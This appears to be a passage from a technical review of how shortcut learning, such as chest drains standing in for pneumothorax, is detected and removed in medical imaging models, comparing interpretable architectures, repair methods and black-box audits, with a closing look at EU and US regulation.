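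The closest studies addressed other questions. Nicolson and colleagues measured how accurate estimates were. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 individual predictions after seeing either heatmaps or redrawn images. The wider literature on explanations for clinicians is also uneven in quality. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy alone, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not significant.

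An audit study with drains could follow the same blinded design as a test with planted cues, using two models trained on the same archive, only one of which depends on drains. Researchers would tell the radiologists what the hospital wants the model for, then ask them first what the model is using and then whether that is acceptable for this purpose. The answers would distinguish radiologists who missed the drain from those who noticed it and still approved the model. Asking some of the radiologists to consider first whether each feature could appear before the diagnosis would also test whether a simple prompt can prevent such approvals.

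## Removing a shortcut after it has been found

An auditor who finds a chest drain among a model's prototypes can delete that prototype and test the model again. If editing a drain into an X-ray still raises the pneumothorax score, other parts of the model must also respond to them, and the displayed prototypes had shown only part of the model's reliance on drains.

A model may also perform poorly after deletion because it never learned to recognise the edge of a collapsed lung. Its score may no longer respond to drains, but it still misses patients who have none. In that case the auditor found the whole shortcut, and the hospital needs a better model, as it did when the hip model abstained. Most repair experiments report worst-group accuracy, which is low whether part of the shortcut remains or the model never learned the signs of disease. To tell the two apart, someone has to change the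 cue itself, as researchers did when they pasted patches onto skin images.

### Deleting prototypes

The simplest way to delete a prototype is to set its weights to zero, but the remaining weights then fit the task less well. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, 31 lay users who looked for planted coloured squares removed an average of 80.8 prototypes each. Setting those prototypes' weights to zero lowered validation accuracy by 6.4 points. Refitting the final layer with a penalty on the deleted prototypes' weights reduced the drop to 0.6 points. However, the penalty only discourages weight on deleted prototypes, and when up to 100 random prototypes were removed from other models this way, the deleted prototypes kept some of their influence.

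The team's own method keeps the network and prototypes fixed and finds the settings of the final weights that keep the training loss below a chosen limit. When a user deletes a prototype, the program picks one that sets its weight to exactly zero, which led to a drop of 0.5 points in the user study. In one example, deleting a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked quite different. An auditor who had accepted the second prototype at its lower weight would need to look at it again.

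If no setting meets the limit, the program warns the user. This happened with a model that sorts skin lesions into seven types. The team judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Deleting nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent, but the program would not delete the tenth. When the team forced that deletion and repeated the other nine, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent.

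The warning is meant to protect against an unreasonable request, but it could also protect a shortcut. The limit depends on the training data, so a model may be unable to meet it without a strong shortcut. The tenth prototype might instead capture real evidence that its badly placed crop doesn't show. The drop in accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, and a user who followed the warning would never find out.

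### Six users and two kinds of model

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, compared deletion with several kinds of retraining. They used PIP-Net and a post-hoc CBM. The post-hoc CBM uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, to score an image against a list of written concepts, then fits a linear layer to the scores. In one task, each model learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using training images in which 95 per cent of each group had the matching background. In the other, it learned to tell cats from dogs, with indoor or outdoor settings as the misleading cue.

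Six computer science graduate students reviewed all four combinations and marked the concepts they considered spurious. The students had two advantages that a radiologist auditing a list of clinical findings would lack. Their instructions explained shortcut learning, with the example of a wolf detector that relies on snow, and the researchers had added likely shortcuts such as "beach" and "forest" to the CBM's concept list.

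Users agreed less about the CBM's concepts, which are words, than about PIP-Net's prototypes, which are image crops. Average agreement on the bird task was 97.9 per cent for the prototypes and 51.4 per cent for the concepts. On the cat and dog task it was 82.4 and 44.8 per cent. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because PIP-Net had 100 to 200 prototypes and the CBM only 10 to 30 concepts.

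The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations. CBDebug is the researchers' own method.

| Treatment | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | CBM, birds | CBM, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Deletion | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
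| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

PIP-Net's average accuracy on the birds was 92.3 per cent, and its worst group scored about 20 points lower. Almost all the users agreed on which prototypes to delete, yet deleting them gained only 2.5 points, about the size of the standard deviations. Either the remaining prototypes still carried information about the background, or the model had learned too little about birds. Enouen and Galhotra name both possibilities, but their results do not show which applies.

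Deletion made the CBM worse on average, and results varied greatly between sessions. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that a model with so few concepts had neglected the useful ones in favour of the background. Deletion can also shift a linear model's predictions towards one class. If users delete "beach", "harbour" and "lake", every image loses points for "waterbird" and the model classifies most birds as landbirds. When GPT-3.5 marked the concepts instead of people, deletion left an average accuracy of 64.6 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 2.5 per cent, as such a shift would produce. A collapse in accuracy after deletion is therefore poor evidence of a hidden shortcut unless someone has also refitted the remaining weights.

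After background concepts were deleted, ordinary retraining led the models to use other background concepts. The CBM's strongest concepts had included "beach", "harbour" and "lake" for waterbirds, and "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. After retraining, they included "water" and "bamboo". In the cat and dog model, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase". The background still helped predict the label in the training images, and the concept list still had unused words for it. A hospital that deleted "chest drain" but kept "tubing" on the list could expect the same result.

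### Label, reweight and augment

CBDebug uses the deleted concepts to change the training data, in three steps:

1. It labels every training image with its scores on the deleted concepts. These scores estimate how strongly the cue is present, so nobody has to label the images by hand.
2. It reweights the images to loosen the link between cue and label. The program makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks the link, and trains a classifier to tell the copy from the original. If the classifier gives an image a probability η of coming from the shuffled copy, the image gets the weight η / (1 − η). An image with η = 0.8 therefore counts four times.
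3. It augments the images that have low weights, which are mostly those where the cue agrees with the label. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches from the deleted prototypes. For the CBM, it blends in a picture of a deleted concept. A waterbird on water might gain some bamboo but keep its label.

The model then retrains on the altered, weighted images.

In the paper's figures for one user's markings, the second step weakened the link between bird type and background but did not remove it. It gave the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set an average weight of 7.1. Perfect background labels would have given each a weight of about 14.7, because about 825 waterbirds would have been on land if bird type and background had been unrelated. After weighting, about 39 per cent of the waterbirds and 88 per cent of the landbirds were on land, compared with 5 and 95 per cent before. The weights may have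 fallen short partly because the marked concepts describe the background imperfectly and partly because of the classifier, whose settings also affected the weights.

CBDebug did better than deletion or ordinary retraining in all four combinations. For PIP-Net on cats and dogs, though, it left the worst group 25 points below the average. For the CBM on birds, reweighting alone reached 55.6 per cent, compared with 51.9 for the full method, but standard deviations of 15 to 16 points make the two hard to rank. Enouen and Galhotra warn that the CBM results depend heavily on how training starts.

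The CBM repair also changed only the final layer and kept the network that produces the concept scores frozen. This kind of repair can move weight from "lake" to "hooked beak", but it cannot correct a "hooked beak" score that responds to water. Similarly, if leakage in a pneumothorax model caused a drain to raise the score for lung lucency, the repair would leave that score uncorrected.

The users worked only on photographs of animals. The one medical test used skin images, and GPT-3.5 marked the concepts. On test sets designed to penalise shortcuts, the repair raised the AUC from 0.39, which is worse than guessing, to 0.58 (standard deviation 0.12), while deletion alone raised it to only 0.42. An AUC of 0.58 is still far too low for clinical use.

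### Forbidding a patch

Bontempelli and colleagues designed ProtoPDebug to stop a deleted shortcut from returning. It shows a user the training images that best match each ProtoPNet prototype. If the user marks a match as a shortcut, the program cuts out the area responsible for 95 per cent of the activation and stores it as a forbidden patch. Retraining then adds a forgetting loss, which is the highest similarity between any of a class's prototypes and any patch forbidden for that class, averaged over the classes. An optional remembering loss rewards similarity to patches the user has approved.

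This worked well on the planted coloured squares. With one forbidden patch for each of the three squares, the model matched a ProtoPNet trained on clean images, though it sometimes used the water behind a bird, which was not among the forbidden patches.

The same problem appeared with natural backgrounds. The team chose the five bird species whose backgrounds misled the model most and corrected the model in rounds. After the user forbade tree branches for one species, the model learned to use a chain instead and had to be corrected again. The average F1, which combines the share of positive calls that are right with the share of true cases found, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. The first display had shown the cues the model was using, but not the ones it would use next, so an auditor has to inspect a repaired model from the beginning.

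On COVID-19 chest X-rays like those in DeGrave and colleagues' study, four rounds of repair raised the model's F1 on Spanish test images from 0.26 to 0.54. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images, so labeling every image positive would score 0.51 on the usual version of F1. The repaired model may therefore have learned little about the disease, although its prototypes no longer showed obvious shortcuts.

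When Enouen and Galhotra applied ProtoPDebug to PIP-Net, worst-group accuracy on the birds was 71.6 per cent, no better than the original 71.9. The method may work better on a planted square, which looks the same in every image, than on a lake or a forest, which a few stored patches cannot represent. A chest drain is probably an intermediate case.

The forgetting loss discourages prototypes from responding to the cue at all, whereas Fel and colleagues penalise only the cue's effect on the output, so their network may still represent the drain.

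### Marking the lesion in mammograms

Both CBDebug and ProtoPDebug need someone to recognise the shortcut. An expert can instead mark the diseased areas in the images, and training can then penalise the model for using other regions. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *IAIA-BL* after an ordinary ProtoPNet reached high validation accuracy on mammograms but its prototypes responded to medically irrelevant regions.

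IAIA-BL is a ProtoPNet that classifies the margin of a breast mass as sharply defined, blurred or spiky, and uses the three margin scores to estimate whether the mass is malignant. A radiologist outlined the relevant part of the margin in a few training images (30 according to the original paper, 15 according to a later paper by some of the same researchers). A fine-annotation loss penalises a prototype for responding outside the outline or anywhere in an image of a different class. For the other images, the loss uses a rough box around the mass instead of an outline.

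The team measured activation precision, the share of a prototype's most active 5 per cent of pixels that fall within the marked area. When the marked area was the whole mass, IAIA-BL scored 0.94 and the ordinary ProtoPNet 0.51, so about half of the ProtoPNet's strongest responses lay outside the mass. Their AUCs for the margin type were much closer, at 0.95 and 0.91 on 78 test images, and the confidence intervals overlapped. A developer who looked only at the AUC would have had little reason to reject the ProtoPNet.

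As with ProtoPNet's boxes, though, a prototype's score could depend partly on the surrounding tissue even if its peak lay on the mass. Unlike Sacha and colleagues, who worked with bird photographs, Barnett and colleagues did not alter the pixels outside the mass to see whether the scores changed.

In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested the trained model on outside images, 103 from Emory University and 425 from iCAD, a company that sells mammography software.

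| Measure | Model | Duke (home hospital) | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation precision | IAIA-BL | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Activation precision | ProtoPNet | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| AUC for margin type | IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| AUC for margin type | ProtoPNet | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| AUC for margin type | Conventional network | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

IAIA-BL's prototypes stayed on the mass at both sites, but its performance fell as much as that of the models without the penalty. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because one radiologist labelled all the Duke margins, several labelled the others, and radiologists often disagree about margins. Emory's boxes were looser, which makes a high activation precision easier to reach.

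Moffett and colleagues' conclusion that background shortcuts cannot explain the drop is too strong. They base it on the prototypes staying on the mass, but the map does not show everything that affects the score. Scanner differences can also change how the mass itself appears, and most of the Duke test images came from GE machines while all the Emory ones came from Hologic machines. An outline can direct the model to a region, but it cannot stop the model from using the contrast or sharpness of the image inside that region.

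### Outlining the pneumothorax

In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (2021), Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues applied expert marking to the chest drain problem. They tested their models on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying down, 760 of whom had a pneumothorax. A chest drain was present in 75 per cent of patients with a pneumothorax on one side, compared with 13 per cent of patients without a pneumothorax.

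Two of their models learned both to classify the image and to locate the detached edge of the lung. The earlier version trained on 112,120 public images, with outlines for 47 per cent of the positive ones. The final version trained on 75,067 images, some from other hospitals, with outlines for all 3,993 positives. The table gives AUCs for one-sided pneumothorax.

| Model | All cases | Cases with a tube | Cases without a tube |
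|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| Final version | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.831 |

The gap between patients with and without tubes shrank from 0.166 to 0.061. The hardest test compared untreated pneumothoraces with healthy lungs that had a tube, so a model that only detected tubes would rank the patients in the wrong order. The earlier version could not separate the two groups at all, while the final version did significantly better for pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm.

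Rueckel and colleagues describe the bias as reduced but not eliminated. The outlines may not account for all of the reduction, because the final version also used images from more hospitals and no positive labels extracted automatically from reports. Some of its training images came from the test hospital, including images of patients with tubes but no pneumothorax, which directly weaken the shortcut. Results from the earlier version suggest that outlining only some of the positives is not enough, since a model can still learn the tube from the rest.

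A model can also be designed to locate the abnormality as part of classifying the image. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) first isolated the lungs, then classified the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax, and detected tubes as a separate task. They report comparable performance with and without tubes. Outlining a pneumothorax may help because it is difficult, and because a model that can classify the image by detecting the tube still can't use the tube to find where the air ends. In Li and colleagues' comparison of foundation models, the best overlap with expert outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.961 for the heart but only 0.478 for a pneumothorax.

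Rueckel and colleagues argue that marking the disease should also protect against shortcuts that nobody has identified, such as other catheters. This is its main advantage over forbidding patches. However, they tested only tubes, and the mammography results suggest that the protection does not extend to cues inside the marked area. Marking the disease also requires an edge to trace. In Rueckel's project, two medical students did much of the tracing and expert radiologists checked it. The team left some pneumothoraces narrower than 1 cm out of training because they were too small to outline. The remaining bias was clearest in that size group, where a missed diagnosis is also most likely.

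## Finding shortcuts without a transparent model

Rueckel's team measured the tube bias left in their pneumothorax models by evaluating them separately on patients with and without tubes. That check needs only the model's scores and tube labels, so it also works on a black box. Several other checks do too, and together they are the baseline for judging prototype models and concept bottleneck models. If an auditor could have found the same shortcut in an ordinary network, the transparent design added little to the audit.

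### Testing at another hospital

The simplest check is to run the finished model on patients from other sites and compare the AUC with the one from the original site. The auditor does not need to suspect a particular cue. However, *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) points out that outside data reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut is missing from those data.

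Chest drains also appear in X-rays from other hospitals. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 24,000 CheXpert X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax. They then tested it on 600 images from CheXpert and 600 from the NIH. Each test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain.

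| Pneumothorax patients in the test | AUC on CheXpert (home) | AUC on NIH images |
|---|---|---|
| Half with a drain | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| All with a drain | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| None with a drain | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The drop from 0.81 to 0.74 would have shown a developer that something was wrong, but not what. If all the pneumothorax patients in the outside sample had already been treated, however, the outside score would have been 0.81, the same as the mixed internal score, and the model would have seemed to generalize perfectly.

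A drop in external performance can also have causes other than shortcuts, such as the different labelling habits that may have hurt the mammography models at Emory. External testing therefore misses some shortcuts and raises false alarms, yet developers often rely on it alone. For example, *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* describes a model for telling COVID-19 from viral pneumonia. The researchers tested it at an independent hospital but acknowledge that this cannot rule out remaining confounding without dedicated shortcut audits. They did not run any such audits, which could have included masking the side markers, the borders or everything outside the lungs.

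### Comparing patients with and without the cue

Once someone suspects a cue, they can label it in the test images and compute the AUC for each group. The table above gives these AUCs for drains. The gap between the groups was 0.08 on the internal test images and 0.16 on the NIH images.

The labels take less expertise than one might expect. For CheXpert, two data science students with no experience of medical imaging learned from reference material what a drain looks like. They labelled images independently, discussed the ones they disagreed on and discarded those they still could not agree on, until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains.

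The choice of comparison images matters more. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues compared both groups of patients with the same drain-free images, so a model that detected only drains would score 1.0 for drained patients and 0.5 for the others. Matching the comparison images to each group by drain status would hide that difference, as it may have done when Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP.

A gap alone does not prove that the model relies on the drain, but the score on undrained patients is useful to a hospital that wants to find new cases, because it estimates how the model will do on the patients it is meant for. The method's serious weakness is that it tests only cues that someone has already thought of.

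### Using the model's errors to find the cue

Slice discovery is meant to remove that requirement by automatically grouping test images and showing a person the groups on which the model does worst. Oakden-Rayner's team tried a basic version with k-means clustering. Olesen, Weng and colleagues developed a more elaborate version in *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) and tested it on the NIH and CheXpert archives.

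Their method compresses the classifier's internal features for each image to 128 numbers with an extra layer, trained on the same diagnosis so that it keeps the information the classifier uses. A clustering algorithm then groups the diseased and healthy images separately. Each group, or slice, gets a Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the model's probability of disease and y is 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one. A patient with a pneumothorax adds 0.64 to the sum if the predicted probability is 0.2, but only 0.01 if it is 0.9. The AUC cannot be computed for a slice because it compares diseased images with healthy ones, and each slice contains only one kind.

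For pneumothorax, the best and worst slices differed in their share of chest drains. The paper reports that drains were more common among the pneumothoraces that the model handled badly, which is the opposite of what a shortcut would produce. This description is probably a slip, because the model gave higher pneumothorax scores to patients with drains in both archives and both sexes, whether or not they had the disease.

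The team then used the finding to explain an earlier result, that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently for men and women even when trained on equal numbers of each. In CheXpert, 23.0 per cent of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, against 14.7 per cent of the women, so a model that relies on drains should raise more false alarms for men. When the team adjusted the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUC was no longer significant.

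The atelectasis results are more impressive because the method led the team to a cue they had not been looking for. They inspected the best and worst slices by eye and noticed that the slices differed in how often their images showed electrocardiogram (ECG) cables. They then labelled 100 images from each slice.

| Patients | Images with ECG cables, worst slice (%) | Images with ECG cables, best slice (%) |
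|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 50 | 99 |
| Without atelectasis | 95 | 10 |

This pattern is what one would expect if cables raise the atelectasis score. Finding it took 400 labels, whereas labelling a whole archive would have taken tens of thousands. The explanation is still only a strong hypothesis, because Olesen and colleagues did not erase the cables to see whether the scores changed, and patients on heart monitors differ from other patients in many ways.

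A person also has to see what the images in a slice have in common. Non-experts did this when the shared feature was a cable, but they would not recognize file compression or a manufacturer's processing. The team lists interpreting harder slices as an open problem. Scan records could help with these slices, as they would with prototype crops.

### Hiding the lungs

If a model can diagnose a lung disease without seeing the lungs, it must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish archive. They used automatically drawn lung outlines to make four altered copies of the images. Two copies had the lungs blacked out, and two had everything except the lungs blacked out. In each pair, one mask followed the lung outline and the other was a rectangle. They trained networks on the original images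 and on each altered copy, then tested every network on all five versions.

Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the rectangular area around the lungs removed still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. Simple models that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the rest of the image contained predictive information beyond those three variables.

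That result shows what information is available outside the lungs, but an ordinary network may not use it. The networks trained on full images give better evidence, because they did better on all five diagnoses with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. In the 2024 version of *Mask of truth*, the AUC for effusion was 0.86 with the lungs hidden and 0.47 with only the lungs visible.

To check whether the altered images still contained real signs of disease, the team showed 75 images from the different versions to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images without lungs included 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are missing.

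The method has the attraction of needing no list of cues, only an outline of where the disease should be. However, it has at least three weaknesses:

- A network that trained on whole X-rays has never seen one with black shapes in it, so part of the drop to 0.47 may come from the strangeness of the image. When the visible area was a rectangle that included the lungs and their surroundings, the AUC was 0.91.
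- The outline itself can carry information. Fluid changes the visible shape of a lung, so a black shape cut to fit that lung may reveal the effusion it was supposed to hide.
- A cue inside the lungs disappears along with them. A chest drain usually crosses the lung field, so the mask would hide most of it and the model might seem less dependent on tubes than it is.

An experiment with photographs of the back of the eye shows how much the last weakness can matter. Doctors check for glaucoma by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and especially the proportion of it taken up by a central hollow. Networks trained and tested without the disc had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, while those that saw only the disc reached 0.78, as one would expect of a sound model. But when the team slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma images, the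 AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0, apparently because it responded to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

Sourget and colleagues describe masking as a way to evaluate the risk of shortcut learning and say further analysis is needed to establish whether a shortcut is present.

### Editing a finding into the image

DeGrave's team tested whether a model relied on side markers by swapping them between two X-rays. Swapping works for a small metal letter, but for cues that overlap with anatomy, researchers now use image generators.

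*RoentMod* edits an X-ray according to a short text prompt, such as one asking for a mass in the upper right lung. To look for shortcuts between diseases, the team started with X-rays that had no abnormal findings, added one finding at a time, and recorded how the predictions for the other findings changed. Adding a lung mass, for example, should not raise a sound model's score for a hernia.

All four published models that were tested failed in some way. Adding other diseases raised the predictions of ElixrB, a foundation model, for pneumonia and pulmonary oedema by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ did best, but a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 points.

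Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on whether the edits changed only the requested finding. Two readers, who did not know the prompts, judged 93 per cent of 800 edited images realistic. For six of the eight findings, the requested disease appeared in 89 to 99 per cent of the images, and the team dropped the other two findings from the later tests. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35 to 50 per cent of the images edited to add something else, and in 92 per cent of those with added oedema. If an edit meant to add pneumonia also enlarges the heart, a higher score for an enlarged heart is correct. The problem is smaller for hernias and masses, which rarely appear unless requested. The team also warns that the generator may leave subtle changes that no reader can see but that a classifier could detect.

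Training a new model on real X-rays together with the edited ones raised the AUC on outside data for five of six findings and largely removed the links between diseases. Because each edited image had exactly one added disease, the new model overcorrected slightly and tended to underrate a finding when another was present.

The experiments covered only diseases. To test whether a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains, an auditor would need a tool that convincingly adds or removes a drain, and evidence that the edit leaves the edge of the lung unchanged. As with subgroup comparison, someone also has to choose what to edit.

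### Ranking words by their effect on a black box

Concept bottleneck models have trouble with cues that are missing from a list of clinical findings. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* avoids this problem by using a very long, mostly non-clinical list of the 20,000 most common English words plus some specialist terms. The method examines a model that accepts images and text and answers in words.

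The procedure has four steps:

1. A separate image-and-text model scores every image in a sample for how well it matches each word.
2. For each word, a regression finds the direction v in the target model's internal features that best predicts those scores.
3. As TCAV does, the program measures how sensitive the target model's answer is to that direction. If S is the log-probability of an answer such as "abnormal" and a is the image's internal features, the sensitivity is the average of ∇S(a) · v over the images.
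4. It repeats the calculation on resampled sets of images and keeps only the words whose effect is statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of words.

The third step distinguishes this method from checking which words correlate with which answers. If most of a hospital's pneumonia X-rays carried a certain side marker, an audit based on correlations would flag the marker as a shortcut even if the model ignored it. The team tested this on drawings of simple shapes, using features whose correlation with the label was reversed between the training and audit images. Their method got the direction of the feature's effect right in 92 per cent of 60 runs, compared with 18 per cent for a correlation-based method.

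This is how the "wiring" concept came up in the CheXpert experiment. The word was on the list because the list contains ordinary English, not because anyone had set out to include devices. A radiologist choosing concepts for a bottleneck model would probably have left it out.

The names need checking, however. On skin photographs, the terms "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) both picked out the ink that dermatologists use to mark a spot for biopsy. The team found this by looking at the highest-scoring images, then confirmed the effect by drawing blue and purple dots on generated pictures of skin. The main account of the chest X-ray experiment includes no comparable test with wires, so the evidence that the model relies on them is weaker.

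In the tests with drawings, the method also failed to detect features based on position, such as whether a shape was on the left or the right, which heatmaps show easily. It needs access to the model's internal gradients, so it cannot be used on commercial models that a hospital can reach only over the internet.

### AI agents that sort a network's features

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used AI to do the inspection in the experiment by Fel and colleagues. In that experiment, a real drain predicted the pneumothorax label perfectly.

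The team trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal features as a longer list of which only a few are active at a time. This tends to make each item easier to name. The list had 12,288 features, and the team kept the 120 that best separated the patients with a pneumothorax from the others. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then described what each feature responded to and scored it from 0 to 10. It did this with two different instructions:

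- The "tube agent" rated how clearly a feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. It gave 24 features a score of 8 or more.
- The "spurious agent" rated only whether a feature marked something other than evidence of a pneumothorax. It gave 38 features a score of 8 or more, including drains, ECG leads near the shoulders, printed text and side markers at the top of the image, and the black strip along its edge.

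Neither agent saw any drain labels. The team used the chosen features to score X-rays for the presence of the cue, then used the scores to find which directions in the network the classifier should ignore. With either agent's choices, the repaired classifier's worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded that of a classifier trained on balanced groups in several of the tests.

This is the closest any of the black-box methods has come to an audit that doesn't start from a suspected shortcut. The spurious agent worked from a general description of the problem and classified about a third of the features most closely tied to the label as not being signs of the disease.

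The set-up made the task easier in ways that a hospital could not copy. The team used drain labels to choose the repair's settings and to assemble the 600 X-rays scored with the agents' features, which included equal numbers of patients with and without drains for each diagnosis. A cue that predicts the diagnosis perfectly is also bound to appear among the 120 features that best separate the classes, whereas a weaker one might not. Because the repair suppressed the other cues together, the experiment does not show which of them affected the classifier. The text markers and borders may have mattered a great deal or not at all.

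People can do the same sorting. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) start with images or internal features on which a model behaves unusually and ask developers and medical experts which of them are artefacts. From a few confirmed examples, they compute a direction that represents the artefact and rank all the other images by how far they lie along it. A person checks the top of the ranking, corrects the labels and repeats the process. This would help find a rare hospital tag, which an auditor opening X-rays at random could easily miss. But a single direction can mix an artefact with real evidence, for example when the colours of a skin lesion overlap with natural variation in skin tone.

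### What each check requires and proves

The table compares these checks with the two families of interpretable models.

| Check | Must the cue be known? | Must it be visible? | Does it prove reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at another hospital | No | No | No, a drop can have other causes |
| Compare patients with and without the cue | Yes | No, if records identify it | No, the groups may differ in other ways |
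| Slice discovery | No | Yes, for someone to name it | No |
| Hide the lungs | No, only where the disease should be | No | Partly, and only for cues outside the lungs |
| Edit the image | Yes | No | Yes, if nothing else changes |
| Visual concept ranking | No, but a word must fit it | Mostly | Partly, an edit should confirm it |
| Sort internal features | No | Yes | Only after suppressing the feature |
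| Prototype model | No | Yes | Partly, since a crop can misstate what it matches |
| Concept bottleneck model | Yes, to be on the list | No | Partly, since a score can leak |

No row has the best answer to all three questions. The checks that start without a suspected shortcut mostly end with a person looking at a set of images and deciding what they have in common and whether it is improper, as with a prototype display. An auditor who accepts a chest drain as good evidence in a prototype crop would probably accept it in a slice or a list of words too. The practical solution is to combine a method that suggests cues with one that tests them, as the dermatology team did when they drew ink dots on skin.

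A prototype model could add something in an archive where the shortcut never fails. Slice discovery depends on errors, and if every pneumothorax patient in the archive has a drain and nobody else does, as in Goodfire's training set, a model that detects drains makes no errors on held-back patients from the same archive. There is then no weak slice to inspect, but a prototype containing a drain would still be visible. The network's internal features would be visible too, though, and a hospital could read them without replacing its existing model. None of these studies ran its check alongside a prototype or concept model on the same archive, so nobody has counted the shortcuts that only the transparent model would have caught.

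### What regulators ask of developers

Regulators have asked for evidence and usable information, but not for inherently interpretable models. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk. It requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret and use their output appropriately, and requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety. A black box with clear instructions and documented limits could satisfy that wording. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that developers report performance for relevant patient subgroups and explain the device clearly to its users.

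The two texts come closest to addressing shortcuts in their passages on biased data and subgroups. But a developer could report full results by age and sex without separating patients who have a chest drain from those who don't.
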